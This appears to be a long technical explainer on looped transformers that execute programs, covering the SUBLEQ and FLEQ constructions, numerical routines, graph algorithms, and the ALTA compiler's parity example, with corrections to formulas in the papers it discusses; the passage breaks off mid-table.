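In column 4, b is 0 and the result is 2t − m, which is the scratchpad's value. The other memory columns also have b = 0, but each attends only to itself, so t equals m and the formula adds nothing. In the scratchpad, −C makes both ReLUs output 0.

Both the preprint and the conference version have a plus sign before the second ReLU. This has to be a minus, as in the read formula, because with a plus, writing −1 over +1 would leave 3 in memory.

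### Adding, testing and jumping

The machine needs addition to subtract and to advance the program counter. A single MLP can add two binary numbers without carrying from one bit to the next. To find bit i of the sum, counting from the lowest, it takes the number formed by the lowest i bits of each input, now written with 0 and 1, and adds the two to get S. Bit i is 1 exactly when S lies between 2^(i−1) and 2^i − 1 or between 3·2^(i−1) and 2^(i+1) − 1. Two ReLUs can test whether a whole number S has reached a threshold k, because ReLU(S − k + 1) − ReLU(S − k) is 0 below k and 1 from k upwards. Three thresholds mark off the two ranges, so each bit takes six hidden units, plus two that erase the old value from the residual stream.

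To go from command 5 to command 6, the MLP adds 001 to 101. For the lowest bit, S = 2, which is neither 1 nor 3, so the bit is 0. For the second bit, S = 2, which is between 2 and 3, so the bit is 1. For the third bit, S = 6, which is between 4 and 7, so the bit is 1. The result is 110, or 6.

Subtraction is addition of a negative number. In two's complement, one negates a number by flipping all its bits and adding 1.

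Next, the transformer tests whether the result is at most zero. An integer is negative if its top bit, b_N, is +1, and it is zero if every bit is −1. The flag should be 1 in these two cases and 0 otherwise. The formula in both versions of the paper is

```
flag = ReLU(b_N) + ReLU(1 + N − Σb)
```

where Σb is the sum of all N bits. The first term is right, but the second is not. The sum is never more than N, so the second term is always at least 1, and a positive result would set the flag too. For zero, where Σb = −N, the term comes to 2N + 1. The formula works with the sign of N reversed:

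```
flag = ReLU(b_N) + ReLU(1 − N − Σb)
```

If every bit is −1, the second term is now 1 − N + N = 1. Changing one bit to +1 raises the sum by 2, so the term becomes ReLU(−1) = 0. For the four-bit number 1, whose bits add up to −2, the printed formula gives 7 and the corrected one gives 0. The error affects only this formula, not the construction as a whole.

The flag then chooses between two addresses, the next command in line (p_next) and the jump target (p_c):

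```
counter = 2·ReLU(p_next − flag)
        + 2·ReLU(p_c − (1 − flag)) − 1
```

The MLP applies this to each ±1 bit separately. If the flag is 0, the second ReLU receives p_c − 1, which is never positive, so it outputs 0 and leaves 2·ReLU(p_next) − 1. This equals p_next whether the bit is +1 or −1, so the counter becomes p_next. If the flag is 1, the first ReLU outputs 0 instead, and the counter becomes p_c.

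### One instruction, layer by layer

The example's first pass executes SUBLEQ(3, 4, 7), with 2 in cell 3 and 3 in cell 4.

1. Layer 1 reads column 5. The scratchpad now has the addresses 3, 4 and 7.
2. Layer 2 reads both operands at once, which is why the transformer needs two attention heads. One head follows the pointer to cell 3 and brings back 2, and the other follows the pointer to cell 4 and brings back 3.
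3. Layers 3 to 5 subtract. The first flips 0010 to 1101, the second adds 1 to get 1110, and the third adds 0011. Without the carry out of the top bit, the answer is 0001, or 1. The attention parts of these layers do nothing, because their value matrices are zero.
4. Layer 6 writes 1 to cell 4.
5. Layers 7 to 9 compute the flag, which is 0 because 1 is positive, advance the counter from 5 to 6, and select the 6 over the jump target 7.
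6. Layer 10 rounds every entry to −1, 0 or 1.

The output has the same layout as the input, with a new number in cell 4 and a new program counter, so it can go straight back in. The whole run looks like this:

| Pass | Counter | Subtraction | At most zero? | Next counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 | no | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 − 0 = 0 | yes | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | yes | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | −1 − 0 = −1 | yes | 7 |

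The January 2023 preprint gives nine layers, two heads and a width of O(log n + N). The conference version gives ten layers, which is what the steps add up to. It also gives the width as O(log n + log N), which can't be right, because each column stores an integer as N separate bits.

Nine layers are possible. Flipping a ±1 bit only changes its sign, so the next layer can do it through its input weights. The adder could also add the extra 1 along with the two numbers, since the total stays within the ranges it tests, and the subtraction would then fit into one layer. The published depth is therefore a loose upper bound.

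Later designs use fewer layers. ALTA's interpreter takes three per instruction. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the 2023 paper's authors, writes in *Can You Train a Computer?* that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, set the weights of a four-layer version by hand. That version has a separate token for each of about 65,000 integer values, which saves layers but would make it hard to extend to larger integers.

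### Why depth stays the same and running time doesn't

Each pass through the layers executes the instruction that the counter points to. A longer program needs a longer input but no additional layers. The width grows slightly because addresses get longer. Doubling the number of columns adds one bit to each address and eight dimensions to the residual stream.

The number of passes depends on how many instructions the program executes, which may differ greatly from the number it contains. The example program has three instructions and reaches its end after three passes. With 7 in cell 4 and 1 in cell 3, the same instructions take 13 passes, seven for the subtractions and six for the jumps back.

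The looped transformer uses a lot of computation to perform one subtraction. Full attention compares every column with every other, so with 1,000 columns each head makes a million comparisons per layer, and executing one instruction takes nine or ten layers. Giannou and colleagues point out that only the scratchpad needs to attend to all columns. Restricting attention this way makes the computation per layer grow in proportion to the number of columns instead of its square. In the conference version, they also acknowledge that running an algorithm directly may be more efficient and that they had not tested the constructions for efficiency. Papailiopoulos says that the group ran the machine on real programs, including sorting.

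The claim that such a network can compute anything depends more on the loop than on attention. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) makes the same argument with a looped 23-layer MLP that has no attention. That MLP works on one bit at a time and passes the carry along, so subtracting d-bit numbers takes d loops, whereas the transformer's adder handles all the bits together.

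The 2023 paper also replaces the single subtraction with a choice of general functions, such as matrix multiplication, which makes programs much shorter.

### Errors over many passes

Softmax never gives a wrong address a weight of exactly zero, so every read and write introduces a small error. The SUBLEQ machine can remove these errors because the correct value of each entry is always −1, 0 or 1. If no entry x is off by more than ε, and ε is less than 1/2, the last layer restores the exact value with

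```
x_clean = [ReLU(x + 1 − ε) − ReLU(x + ε)
         + ReLU(x − ε) − ReLU(x − 1 + ε)] / (1 − 2ε) − 1
```

This function has flat steps at −1, 0 and 1 with steep ramps in between, so it rounds a table entry of 0.03 to 0 and an entry of 0.98 to 1. Because this removes the errors before the next pass, a λ large enough for one pass is large enough for any number of passes.

The errors have to stay small until the end of the pass because the rounding comes after the arithmetic. In a 32-bit integer, the adder gives the top bit about two billion times the weight of the lowest bit, so a tiny leak into the top bit could make the sum wrong. A larger λ prevents this, since each increase of 1 cuts the main leak by a factor of about seven.

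Numerical precision is harder to fix. For 32-bit integers, some neurons in the adder must receive exact totals of up to about 2³³, but the common 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴. Giannou and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not thoroughly analyze finite precision. Splitting integers into shorter pieces would avoid the problem but would require more layers or more passes.

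Rounding can't correct errors when the memory holds arbitrary real numbers, as it does once general functions replace subtraction, because any nearby value could be the right one. Errors then add up from pass to pass. Giannou and colleagues limit the error of each of T operations to ε/T, which keeps the total below ε, provided no operation magnifies the errors it inherits. For reads and writes, this requires λ > ln(Gdn³T/ε), so going from one operation to a million raises the required λ by only about 14. But λ is part of the weights, so it has to be chosen in advance, and any value covers only a limited number of operations.

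Papailiopoulos and Claude Code trained a standard transformer with six layers and a width of 256 to execute single SUBLEQ instructions on a memory of 32 eight-bit cells. The trained model has no guaranteed rounding, but it got all of about 3,700 held-out steps right. When looped on programs it had not seen in training, such as multiplication and integer square roots, it gave the correct result in more than 99.5% of about 800 runs, the longest of which took 61 steps.

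Nearly all the trained model's mistakes were in copying cells that should have stayed the same. The compiled machine needs almost nothing extra to copy these cells, because the residual stream carries old values forward and the write formula adds nothing to cells the pointer doesn't select. The trained model has to produce all 33 positions again at every step, although usually only two change. Even at 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance of 10,000 correct steps in a row is about 37%.

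### Finite memory and the claim of universality

SUBLEQ is universal only with unlimited memory, which an input table of fixed size doesn't provide. The example has four memory cells of four bits each, which can hold 65,536 different combinations, and the program counter can point to any of three commands, so there are 196,608 possible states. Once a state recurs, the machine repeats the same sequence forever, so a program that has not reached its end after 196,608 passes never will. A larger table has more states but still a finite number, whereas a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, has an unlimited tape.

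The construction is a recipe for a family of transformers, all with the same depth, whose width grows with the memory they must address and the integers they must store. Moving to a larger member of the family means computing new and larger weight matrices. Like an ordinary computer, each transformer is finite, so it is not strictly Turing complete, though it is reasonable to call it general-purpose. Several earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete kept the network fixed but relied on numbers of very high or unlimited precision.

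A program can't modify its own commands, and each command names at most two memory cells, so a program of k commands can use at most 2k cells, however many columns the table has. A given program can therefore gain memory without limit only if the integers grow, as they do in a Minsky machine, and each additional bit adds three dimensions to the width.

Papailiopoulos now describes the paper as early proof that a model with fixed parameters can go arbitrarily far by computing for longer. The construction supports this only for programs whose data fit in the table, which the same nine or ten layers can execute however long they run. When a problem's memory needs keep growing, more passes through the network eventually only repeat earlier states.

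## From one instruction to numerical algorithms (2023–2025)

SUBLEQ can express any program, but multiplying two numbers takes a loop of subtractions, and each subtraction takes a full pass through the transformer. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* therefore also describes a machine whose instruction can call built-in functions, such as matrix multiplication. A program for inverting a matrix then needs only nine instructions, but the transformer is larger and its answers are approximate.

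### An instruction that calls a function

The new instruction is called FLEQ:

```
mem[c] = f_m(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] ≤ 0, go to instruction p
otherwise, go to the next instruction
```

The number m selects one of M functions that the weights implement. SUBLEQ is the special case where the only function is subtraction and both c and flag equal b. A programmer can prevent the jump by pointing the flag at a cell that always holds 1, or get only the jump by sending the function's result to an unused cell.

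A cell can hold a number, a vector or a matrix with up to d rows and d columns. A matrix occupies neighbouring columns of the input table, and its address is that of its first column. The scratchpad now has many columns. Each copies the current instruction and adds its own offset to the addresses, so the first scratchpad column fetches the first column of the matrix, the second fetches the second, and so on.

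Each function has its own attention heads and its own strip of rows in the scratchpad. An MLP copies the operands into the strip of the called function, m, and leaves the other strips at zero. All M functions then run in parallel, and another MLP reads the result from strip m. The machine writes the result to memory and updates the program counter much as the SUBLEQ machine does.

Because the functions run in parallel, the transformer's depth depends only on the deepest function. If function i needs l_i layers and h_i heads, Giannou and colleagues prove that 9 + max(l_i) layers, Σh_i heads and a width of O(Md + log n) are enough, where n is the number of columns. For example, adding a two-layer function to a machine that already has a four-layer one makes the transformer wider without adding layers.

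### Sigmoids from the softmax

Functions such as the square root come from attention itself. Suppose a query scores z + ln K against one column and 0 against K others. The softmax gives the first column a weight of

```
e^(z + ln K) / (e^(z + ln K) + K) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

This is the sigmoid function σ(z), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the first column holds c and the others hold 0, the head outputs c·σ(z). The score can be any linear function of the input x, so m heads can compute a sum of m different sigmoids.

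A very steep sigmoid is almost a step, and enough steps can follow any reasonable curve. To approximate √x to within ε, Giannou and colleagues place steps of height ε at x = ε², 4ε², 9ε² and so on. With ε = 0.1, covering 0 to 100 takes 100 steps. At x = 50, the staircase has reached 7.0, and the true root is about 7.07.

For more general functions, they rely on a 1993 theorem by A. R. Barron. If a function is smooth enough (in a sense defined by its Fourier transform), m sigmoids can approximate it with an error of O(1/√m). Reducing the error tenfold may therefore require 100 times as many sigmoids.

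The same heads can compute several functions. Head i stores one slope vector a_ji and one coefficient c_ji for each function j. The input includes a one-hot code for j, and multiplying the head's key and value matrices by this code picks out a_ji and c_ji. Changing the function therefore requires changing only the input. The whole block takes three layers: one to line up the input, one to compute the sigmoids, and one to move the answer to the output columns.

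Another version uses one head and spreads the m sigmoids over m columns. Each column needs its own one-hot label, so the width, rather than the number of heads, grows with m.

### Multiplying and transposing matrices

Attention already computes dot products when it scores queries against keys. If the columns of two matrices A and B serve as both queries and keys, the scores include every entry of AᵀB. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, so the construction has to undo the exponentiation.

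It multiplies each score z by a small constant c, because e^(cz) is close to 1 + cz when cz is small. It also adds columns with a large constant score C. These take nearly all the attention, so the softmax denominator hardly depends on the data, and the value matrix can cancel it with a fixed factor. The head outputs approximately 1 + cz, and the MLP recovers z from this.

To multiply 2 by 3 with c = 0.001 and C = 20, the head outputs 1.006018. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.001 gives 6.018. With c = 0.0001, the answer improves to 6.0018. A second layer copies the product to its place, so multiplication takes two layers. Giannou and colleagues contrast this with a plain ReLU network, whose depth must grow with log(1/ε) to square a number to within ε.

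That comparison does not account for numerical precision. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. With c = 10⁻⁶, rounding alone can therefore change the product by 0.06, so below some value, reducing c further makes the answer less accurate.

Transposition takes four layers. The transformer first joins the rows of the matrix end to end into one long row. Each entry has two addresses, its row and its column, and an attention head matches each pair (i, j) with (j, i). For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the long row 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last layers split it back into rows (1, 3) and (2, 4). For a d-by-d matrix, the long row needs d² scratchpad columns, or 900 when d is 30.

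### Inverting a matrix by Newton's iteration

Newton's iteration finds the inverse of a matrix A by improving a guess X over and over:

```
X_new = X(2I − AX)
```

Here I is the identity matrix. The error I − AX becomes (I − AX)² at each step, so it shrinks very quickly once it is small. As a FLEQ program, with `mul(u, v)` standing for uᵀv, the iteration looks like this:

```
Start: a = A, p = 2I, x = εI, y = 0, q = −1, t = −T

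1  x = mul(x, a)
2  a = transpose(a)
3  y = mul(a, x)
4  y = sub(p, y)
5  y = transpose(y)
6  x = mul(x, y)
7  t = sub(t, q)
8  if t ≤ 0, go to instruction 3
9  end
```

Instruction 1 sets the first guess to εA. Instructions 3 and 4 compute 2I − AX, instruction 6 updates the guess, and instruction 7 adds 1 to the counter by subtracting −1.

Transposing a single number doesn't change it. If A = 4 and ε = 0.025, the first guess is 0.1. The counter in this example starts at −4.

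| Iteration | y = 4x | 2 − y | New x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.2176 |
| 3 | 0.8704 | 1.1296 | 0.245801 |
| 4 | 0.983204 | 1.016796 | 0.249929 |
| 5 | 0.999718 | 1.000282 | 0.25000 |

The program takes 32 passes, two for the first two instructions and six for each of the five iterations. Each pass goes through 13 layers, so the machine applies 416 layers to compute 1/4. Newton's iteration can recover from any guess close to the answer, so small errors in the early products do little harm, but errors in the last step remain in the result.

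For matrices, instruction 6 has to transpose its second operand instead of its first, or the new guess comes out transposed. Giannou and colleagues also provide a multiplication block that transposes the second operand, but their listing uses the same name for both blocks.

The first guess can also fail. Their result guarantees that the transformer follows the iteration closely, but not that the iteration finds the inverse. If the first guess is εA, the initial error is I − εA². For a rotation by 90 degrees, A² is −I, so the error starts at (1 + ε)I and grows. With a small enough ε, εA works for every invertible symmetric matrix, while the usual first guess, a small multiple of Aᵀ, works for every invertible matrix.

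### A calculator, eigenvectors and gradient descent

Giannou and colleagues give these sizes for their numerical programs. The calculator runs n operations, and D is the number of training examples.

| Program | Layers | Heads | Width | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 12 | m | O(log n) | O(1/√m) for inverses, up to log factors; O(1/m) for square roots |
| Matrix inversion | 13 | 1 | O(d) | Any ε > 0 |
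| Power iteration | 13 | 1 | O(d) | Any ε > 0 |
| Gradient descent, two-layer network | 13 | 1 | O(log D + d) | Any ε > 0 |

The layer counts follow from the general formula. The calculator's deepest functions take three layers and transposition takes four, which gives totals of 12 and 13. The single head does not fit the formula, which adds up the heads of all the functions. Matrix inversion uses multiplication, subtraction and transposition, so it should need at least three heads. The detailed construction also uses three heads to fetch data from memory.

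The calculator adds, subtracts, multiplies, inverts, takes square roots and divides by 100. It can compute √(1/((a + b − c)·d))/100 in six instructions, which gives 0.0025 for a = 5, b = 4, c = 1 and d = 2. Inverses are hard to compute near zero, where 1/x changes fastest, so the guarantee covers only operands with absolute value above about 1/√m.

The guarantee for square roots, an error of O(1/m) for operands up to O(m²), appears too strong. The staircase needs about √C/ε steps to cover the range from 0 to C with error ε. With m steps, an error of O(1/m) is therefore possible only if C stays constant, and at C = m² the error no longer shrinks as m grows.

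Power iteration finds the eigenvector of a matrix whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. It starts with a vector of ones, multiplies it by the matrix many times, and then scales the result to length 1. To scale it, the program multiplies by 1/√S, where S is the vector's squared length. It computes 1/√S with a second Newton iteration, x_new = x(3 − Sx²)/2, instead of the calculator's approximate functions. This iteration starts at x = 1 and reliably reaches the right value only if S is below 3, so the user has to scale the matrix beforehand.

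A looped transformer with fixed weights can also perform gradient descent on a smaller model stored in its memory. For a linear model, each step replaces the weights w with w − η(w·x − y)x, where x is an example, y is its label and η is the step size. With one weight, w = 1, x = 2, y = 6 and η = 0.1, the first two steps give 1.8 and 2.28, and further steps approach 3. Earlier constructions needed layers in proportion to the number of learning steps, whereas the looped transformer only needs more passes through the same layers.

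The program moves to the next example by adding 1 to the addresses inside its own instructions. SUBLEQ programs on the 2023 machine cannot modify their own instructions. Without this ability, the program would need separate instructions for every example, about 7D in total.

For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, the program also runs backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the error. The listing for one example has 35 instructions, nine of which form a loop over the hidden neurons. The machine has no function for the elementwise product of two vectors, so the program must handle the neurons one at a time.

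The fixed size depends on using sigmoid neurons and squared error. For other activation functions or losses, the transformer has to approximate their derivatives with sums of sigmoids, accurately enough that errors don't build up. The number of heads, or the width in the one-head version, then grows polynomially with the number of steps times the number of examples. The conference version of *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* suggests computing the derivatives with an inner Newton-style loop instead, which keeps the transformer small but takes more passes.

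### Proofs, listings and experiments

These results prove that suitable weights exist and give the matrices explicitly, but they don't measure how well the resulting model works on a real computer. Both versions of the paper leave it to future work to implement the linear algebra programs and measure their errors, although the conference version links to code.

The listings contain mistakes that a test run would have exposed. The power iteration program stores its incremented counter in one cell but tests another, so it never leaves its first loop. The loop in the backpropagation program also never ends, because it keeps testing a flag computed before the loop began. Both mistakes are easy to repair and do not affect the proofs about the individual functions.

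The assumption that no operation magnifies earlier errors is a more serious practical limit. For matrices that violate it, Giannou and colleagues rescale the permitted error. If a program multiplies by a matrix that can double an error, 50 multiplications can magnify it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The constants in the weights can compensate in theory, but ordinary floating-point numbers allow almost no such compensation.

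Giannou and colleagues speculate that language models such as GPT-3 might use similar subroutines, but caution that their design is unrelated to how such models are trained. Yang et al. (2023), in *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained looped transformers to fit data from linear models, decision trees and small neural networks. The looped models matched ordinary transformers while using far fewer parameters. This is evidence that a loop suits such tasks, but it does not show whether the trained models run gradient descent or any other algorithm in the 2023 listings.

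### Graph algorithms at constant width

In *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024) designed transformer weights for particular algorithms on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. A graph's adjacency matrix lists the edge weight between every pair of nodes. Putting a row of this matrix in each node's residual vector would make the transformer's width grow with the number of nodes.

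They keep the matrix outside the residual stream and add a type of attention head that multiplies its output by the matrix. When the head selects the current node, this multiplication gives every other node the weight of its edge to the current node. The same transformer weights can then process graphs of different sizes.

Node addresses also have a constant size. Each is a point on a circle, described by a sine and a cosine, whereas the SUBLEQ machine uses log₂ n bits. These addresses are narrower but require more precision to tell apart. With 1,000 evenly spaced nodes, a matching address scores 1 and its neighbour scores about 0.99998, compared with a gap of at least 2 for binary addresses. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis avoid this problem in their proofs by using a "hardmax", which gives all the attention to the highest score. In their experiments, they use softmax with rounding layers.

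| Algorithm | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 17 | 3 |
| Breadth-first search | 17 | 3 |
| Depth-first search | 15 | 3 |
| Strongly connected components | 22 | 4 |
| The first three in one model | 19 | 3 |
| SUBLEQ with the graph as read-only memory | 11 | 3 |

Each MLP here has four weight matrices instead of two, so these layers do more than those of the 2023 machine.

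Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the unvisited node with the shortest known distance and checks whether going through it shortens the route to its neighbours. The transformer checks all neighbours at once, because each node has its own position. Finding the nearest node is slower, because the transformer examines the nodes one by one over successive passes. A flag blocks other changes during this search. A graph with n nodes therefore takes on the order of n² passes.

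Breadth-first and depth-first search reuse the same routine for finding a minimum. Breadth-first search gives each newly found node a larger priority number than the last, so the oldest node comes first, as in a queue. Depth-first search gives each new node a smaller number, so the newest comes first, as in a stack.

The transformer's width stays constant as graphs grow, but the precision of the circle limits the number of nodes, and a constant in the weights limits the size of distances and priority numbers. Beyond these limits, the transformer may give a wrong answer or never stop.

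Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also explain why training has trouble finding such weights. To test whether one number is smaller than another, the network needs a function that jumps from 0 to 1 within a small distance ε. As ε shrinks, the region of good weights narrows and becomes harder for gradient descent to reach. They suggest that trained networks that generalise well may use algorithms without conditional branches.

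### Later work on depth and precision

Turkcan's list of other successors to the 2023 machine includes the attention-free network of *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers*, an extension to hypergraphs (whose edges can join more than two nodes), and work by Xu and Sato on how closely looped transformers can approximate functions. Xu and Sato add an encoding of the current loop, so that the same layers can behave differently in each loop. Turkcan classes all these successors as single-instruction machines and contrasts them with Loom, which has 22 operations. Loom differs less from FLEQ than this contrast suggests, because FLEQ's function number m already serves as an operation code.

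*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) examines how precision and looping affect what transformers can compute in general. It considers transformers that loop on the order of log^d N times, where N is the input length, and that receive up to polynomially many blank tokens as working space. With fixed precision, these transformers solve exactly the problems in AC^d, the class solvable by circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log^d N) with AND, OR and NOT gates. If precision grows with N, they match TC^d, whose circuits can also use gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1.

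These transformers loop far fewer times than the programmable machines because every position can contribute to the computation in every loop. A FLEQ machine executes one instruction per pass, however many columns its table has. For an input of a million tokens and d = 1, log₂ N is about 20.

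## The ALTA language and its compiler (2024)

ALTA (A Language for Transformer Analysis) automatically compiles programs with loops into transformer weights. A programmer writes a loop in a small language embedded in Python, and the compiler turns it into the weights of one transformer layer, which runs repeatedly. Tracr also calculates weights automatically, but it can't compile loops. The looped machines of 2023 can run for as many steps as a program needs, but their designers had to work out every weight by hand.

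Shaw and colleagues developed ALTA at Google and Google DeepMind. Besides the compiler, they wrote an interpreter, ordinary software that runs an ALTA program symbolically and shows every variable's value after each step. The compiled model should give the same outputs as the interpreter, apart from numerical error.

An ALTA program consists of a list of variables, a list of attention heads and an "MLP function", which describes what the MLP does at each position. It also names one variable as the output and can include a condition for halting.

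### One layer, repeated until the work is done

ALTA's compiled models are a form of Universal Transformer, an architecture designed for ordinary training (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, *Universal Transformers*, 2018). A Universal Transformer applies one block, attention followed by a transition function such as an MLP, repeatedly to all positions at once, whereas a standard transformer has a stack of layers with different weights. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) treats this design as the starting point for research on looped language models.

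Dehghani and colleagues also let each position stop at a different time. At every step, the network predicts a halting probability for each position. Once a position halts, the model copies its vector forward unchanged until all positions have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. On a set of question-answering tasks, positions went through 2.3 steps on average when the answer depended on one fact in a story, and 3.8 when it depended on three. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) explains that this kind of halting is soft, meaning a position's final output blends its states at different steps, weighted by the halting probabilities.

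ALTA replaces the learned probability with an exact test. The programmer names a variable and a value, such as `done = 1`, and a position finishes when its variable has that value. If the program has no such condition, the user sets a maximum number of layers.

ALTA implements loops by sharing weights across layers. The shared layer contains the body of the loop, and the residual stream carries the variables from one iteration to the next. Because the layer is the same every time, a program that must do different things at different stages has to track the stage in a variable. Dehghani and colleagues make this easier for a trained Universal Transformer by adding a code for the current step to every vector at every step, whereas ALTA adds its position codes only at the start.

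Language models more often loop by writing intermediate results as tokens and reading them back, as they do when they reason step by step. Earlier researchers had used RASP programs in this way. Shaw and colleagues wanted to know what transformers can do without these extra tokens. The tokens can be inefficient, and they usually require additional supervision in training because gradients can't pass through the choice of a token. Looping over depth also wastes computation, because every layer processes every position. A program that works through 1,000 bits one at a time goes through about 1,000 layers and updates 1,000 positions in each, for about a million updates, although only one update per layer advances the computation.

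### Three types of variable

Every position has its own copy of every variable. ALTA has three types, which the compiler stores in the residual stream as follows.

| Type | Example | Dimensions | Stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical, four possible values | 2 | 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Numerical | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Set, with members from 0 to 3 | {0, 1, 2} | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Tracr has the first two types, with the same encodings. For a numerical variable, an ALTA programmer must also list "buckets", the values the MLP will round it to. For a set variable, the programmer lists every set it may take as its value.

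The programmer chooses each variable's starting value, which can depend on the token, the position, or neither. The compiler puts these values into the tables the transformer uses to turn tokens and positions into vectors. The number of different tokens therefore has to be set before compiling, and so does the number of positions if any variable depends on the position.

### Heads that match queries with keys

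An ALTA attention head consists of the names of four variables: query, key, value and output. At each position, the head looks for positions whose key equals the current position's query and copies their value into the output variable. If the query is a set, the head looks for positions whose key belongs to the set. (The formula for this in the body of the paper has keys and queries swapped, but the appendix has them the right way round.)

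Unlike RASP, ALTA selects positions only by testing whether a key equals the query or belongs to a set given as the query. It has no conditions such as "less than or equal to". This keeps the attention matrices simple, and sets can replace the missing conditions. Tracr's `frac_prevs`, for example, needs a head that selects all positions up to the current one. In ALTA, a programmer could give position 2 the set {0, 1, 2} as its query and use position numbers as keys. The dot product of the set's code with a position's code is 1 if the position belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. An MLP can also compute a query in one layer for a head to use in the next, so these two tests are enough to produce any table of selected and unselected positions.

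When a head selects several positions, it averages their values. This works for numbers, but averaging the codes for the categories 0 and 1 gives (1/2, 1/2), which represents neither category. A head must therefore select exactly one position to copy a categorical variable, and at least one to copy a number. Otherwise the result is undefined, and the interpreter reports an error if the program tries to use it. Tracr avoids empty selections by sending the attention to a special marker at the start of the input.

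### Parity, layer by layer

A sequence of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and parity 0 if it contains an even number. The main example in Shaw and colleagues computes parity from left to right. In simplified notation, the program is:

```
variables
  parity      starts as the input bit
  done        starts as 1 at position 0, and 0 elsewhere
  idx         the position
  idx_left    the position to the left (0 for position 0)

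heads
  parity_left   query idx_left, key idx, value parity
  done_left     query idx_left, key idx, value done

MLP function
  if done = 0 and done_left = 1:
      parity = parity XOR parity_left
      done = 1

output parity; halt when done = 1
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Each position waits until its left neighbour has finished, combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit, and then marks itself as finished.

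On the input [1, 0, 1], `idx` stays 0, 1, 2 and `idx_left` stays 0, 0, 1, while the other variables change as follows. Each cell lists the values at positions 0, 1 and 2 in order, and a dash marks an empty variable.

| After | `parity` | `done` | `parity_left` | `done_left` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| Layer 1, attention | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
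| Layer 1, MLP | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | –, –, – | –, –, – |
| Layer 2, attention | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Layer 2, MLP | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | –, –, – | –, –, – |

In layer 1, position 1 computes 0 XOR 1 = 1 because position 0 has already finished. Position 2 does not update yet, because position 1 had not finished when the attention heads read it. In layer 2, position 2 computes 1 XOR 1 = 0. Every position has now finished, so the model halts with the output [1, 1, 0]. Each entry is the parity of the input up to that point, and the last is the parity of the whole sequence.

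An input of N bits takes N − 1 layers, which all share the same weights, so a longer input needs more computation but no additional layer weights. This version of the program does need more position codes for longer inputs.

In the head for `parity_left`, the query matrix reads the three dimensions of `idx_left`, and the key matrix reads the three dimensions of `idx`. Both multiply these values by a constant λ, which is 100 by default. At position 2, the query is (0, λ, 0), which matches only the key at position 1. That match scores λ² = 10,000 and the other positions score 0, so after the softmax almost all the attention goes to position 1. The value matrix reads the two dimensions of `parity`, and the output matrix writes them into the two dimensions of `parity_left`.

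### From the MLP function to transition rules

The compiler represents the MLP function as transition rules. Each rule lists conditions on some variables and gives one variable a new value when all the conditions hold. If no rule applies to a variable, it keeps its value. The parity program needs seven rules:

| Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `parity` = 0, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity` = 1 |
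| 2 | `parity` = 1, `parity_left` = 1, `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `parity` = 0 |
| 3 | `done` = 0, `done_left` = 1 | `done` = 1 |
| 4 | `parity_left` = 0 | `parity_left` empty |
| 5 | `parity_left` = 1 | `parity_left` empty |
| 6 | `done_left` = 0 | `done_left` empty |
| 7 | `done_left` = 1 | `done_left` empty |

There are no rules for updating `parity` when `parity_left` is 0, because XOR with 0 changes nothing.

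A programmer can supply the rules in two ways. The easier way is to write the MLP function in ordinary Python, which the compiler then runs on every possible combination of variable values. For the parity program with 20 positions, this means 16 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 combinations, because `idx` and `idx_left` are included even though the function never uses them. The programmer can instead build the rules directly, with a tool that tracks which variables the programmer has consulted so far and includes only those as conditions. This almost always produces fewer rules, and Shaw and colleagues used it for all the model sizes they report.

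### One rule as a row and a column

Each rule becomes one hidden unit in the MLP. A row of the first matrix tests the rule's conditions, and a column of the second matrix produces its result. In the example, rule 2 applies at position 2 in the second layer, where `done` is 0 and the other three binary variables are 1.

Its row has a 1 in the dimension for each condition and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying the row by the position's vector counts how many conditions hold. The compiler adds a bias of 1 − N, where N is the number of conditions, which gives −3 here. If all four conditions hold, the hidden unit receives 4 − 3 = 1. If three hold, it receives 0, and if fewer hold, it receives a negative number, which the activation function raises to 0. The unit is therefore 1 when the rule applies and 0 when it doesn't. At position 1 in the first layer, for instance, `parity` is 0, so only three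 conditions hold and the unit is 0.

Rule 2's column contains −1 for `parity` = 1 and +1 for `parity` = 0. When the layer adds this column to the residual stream, it erases the old value and writes the new one. Rules 3, 5 and 7 apply at the same position, and the MLP's output is the sum of all four columns:

| Dimension | Before | Rule 2's row | Rule 2's column | Sum of rules 2, 3, 5 and 7 | After |
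|---|---|---|---|---|---|
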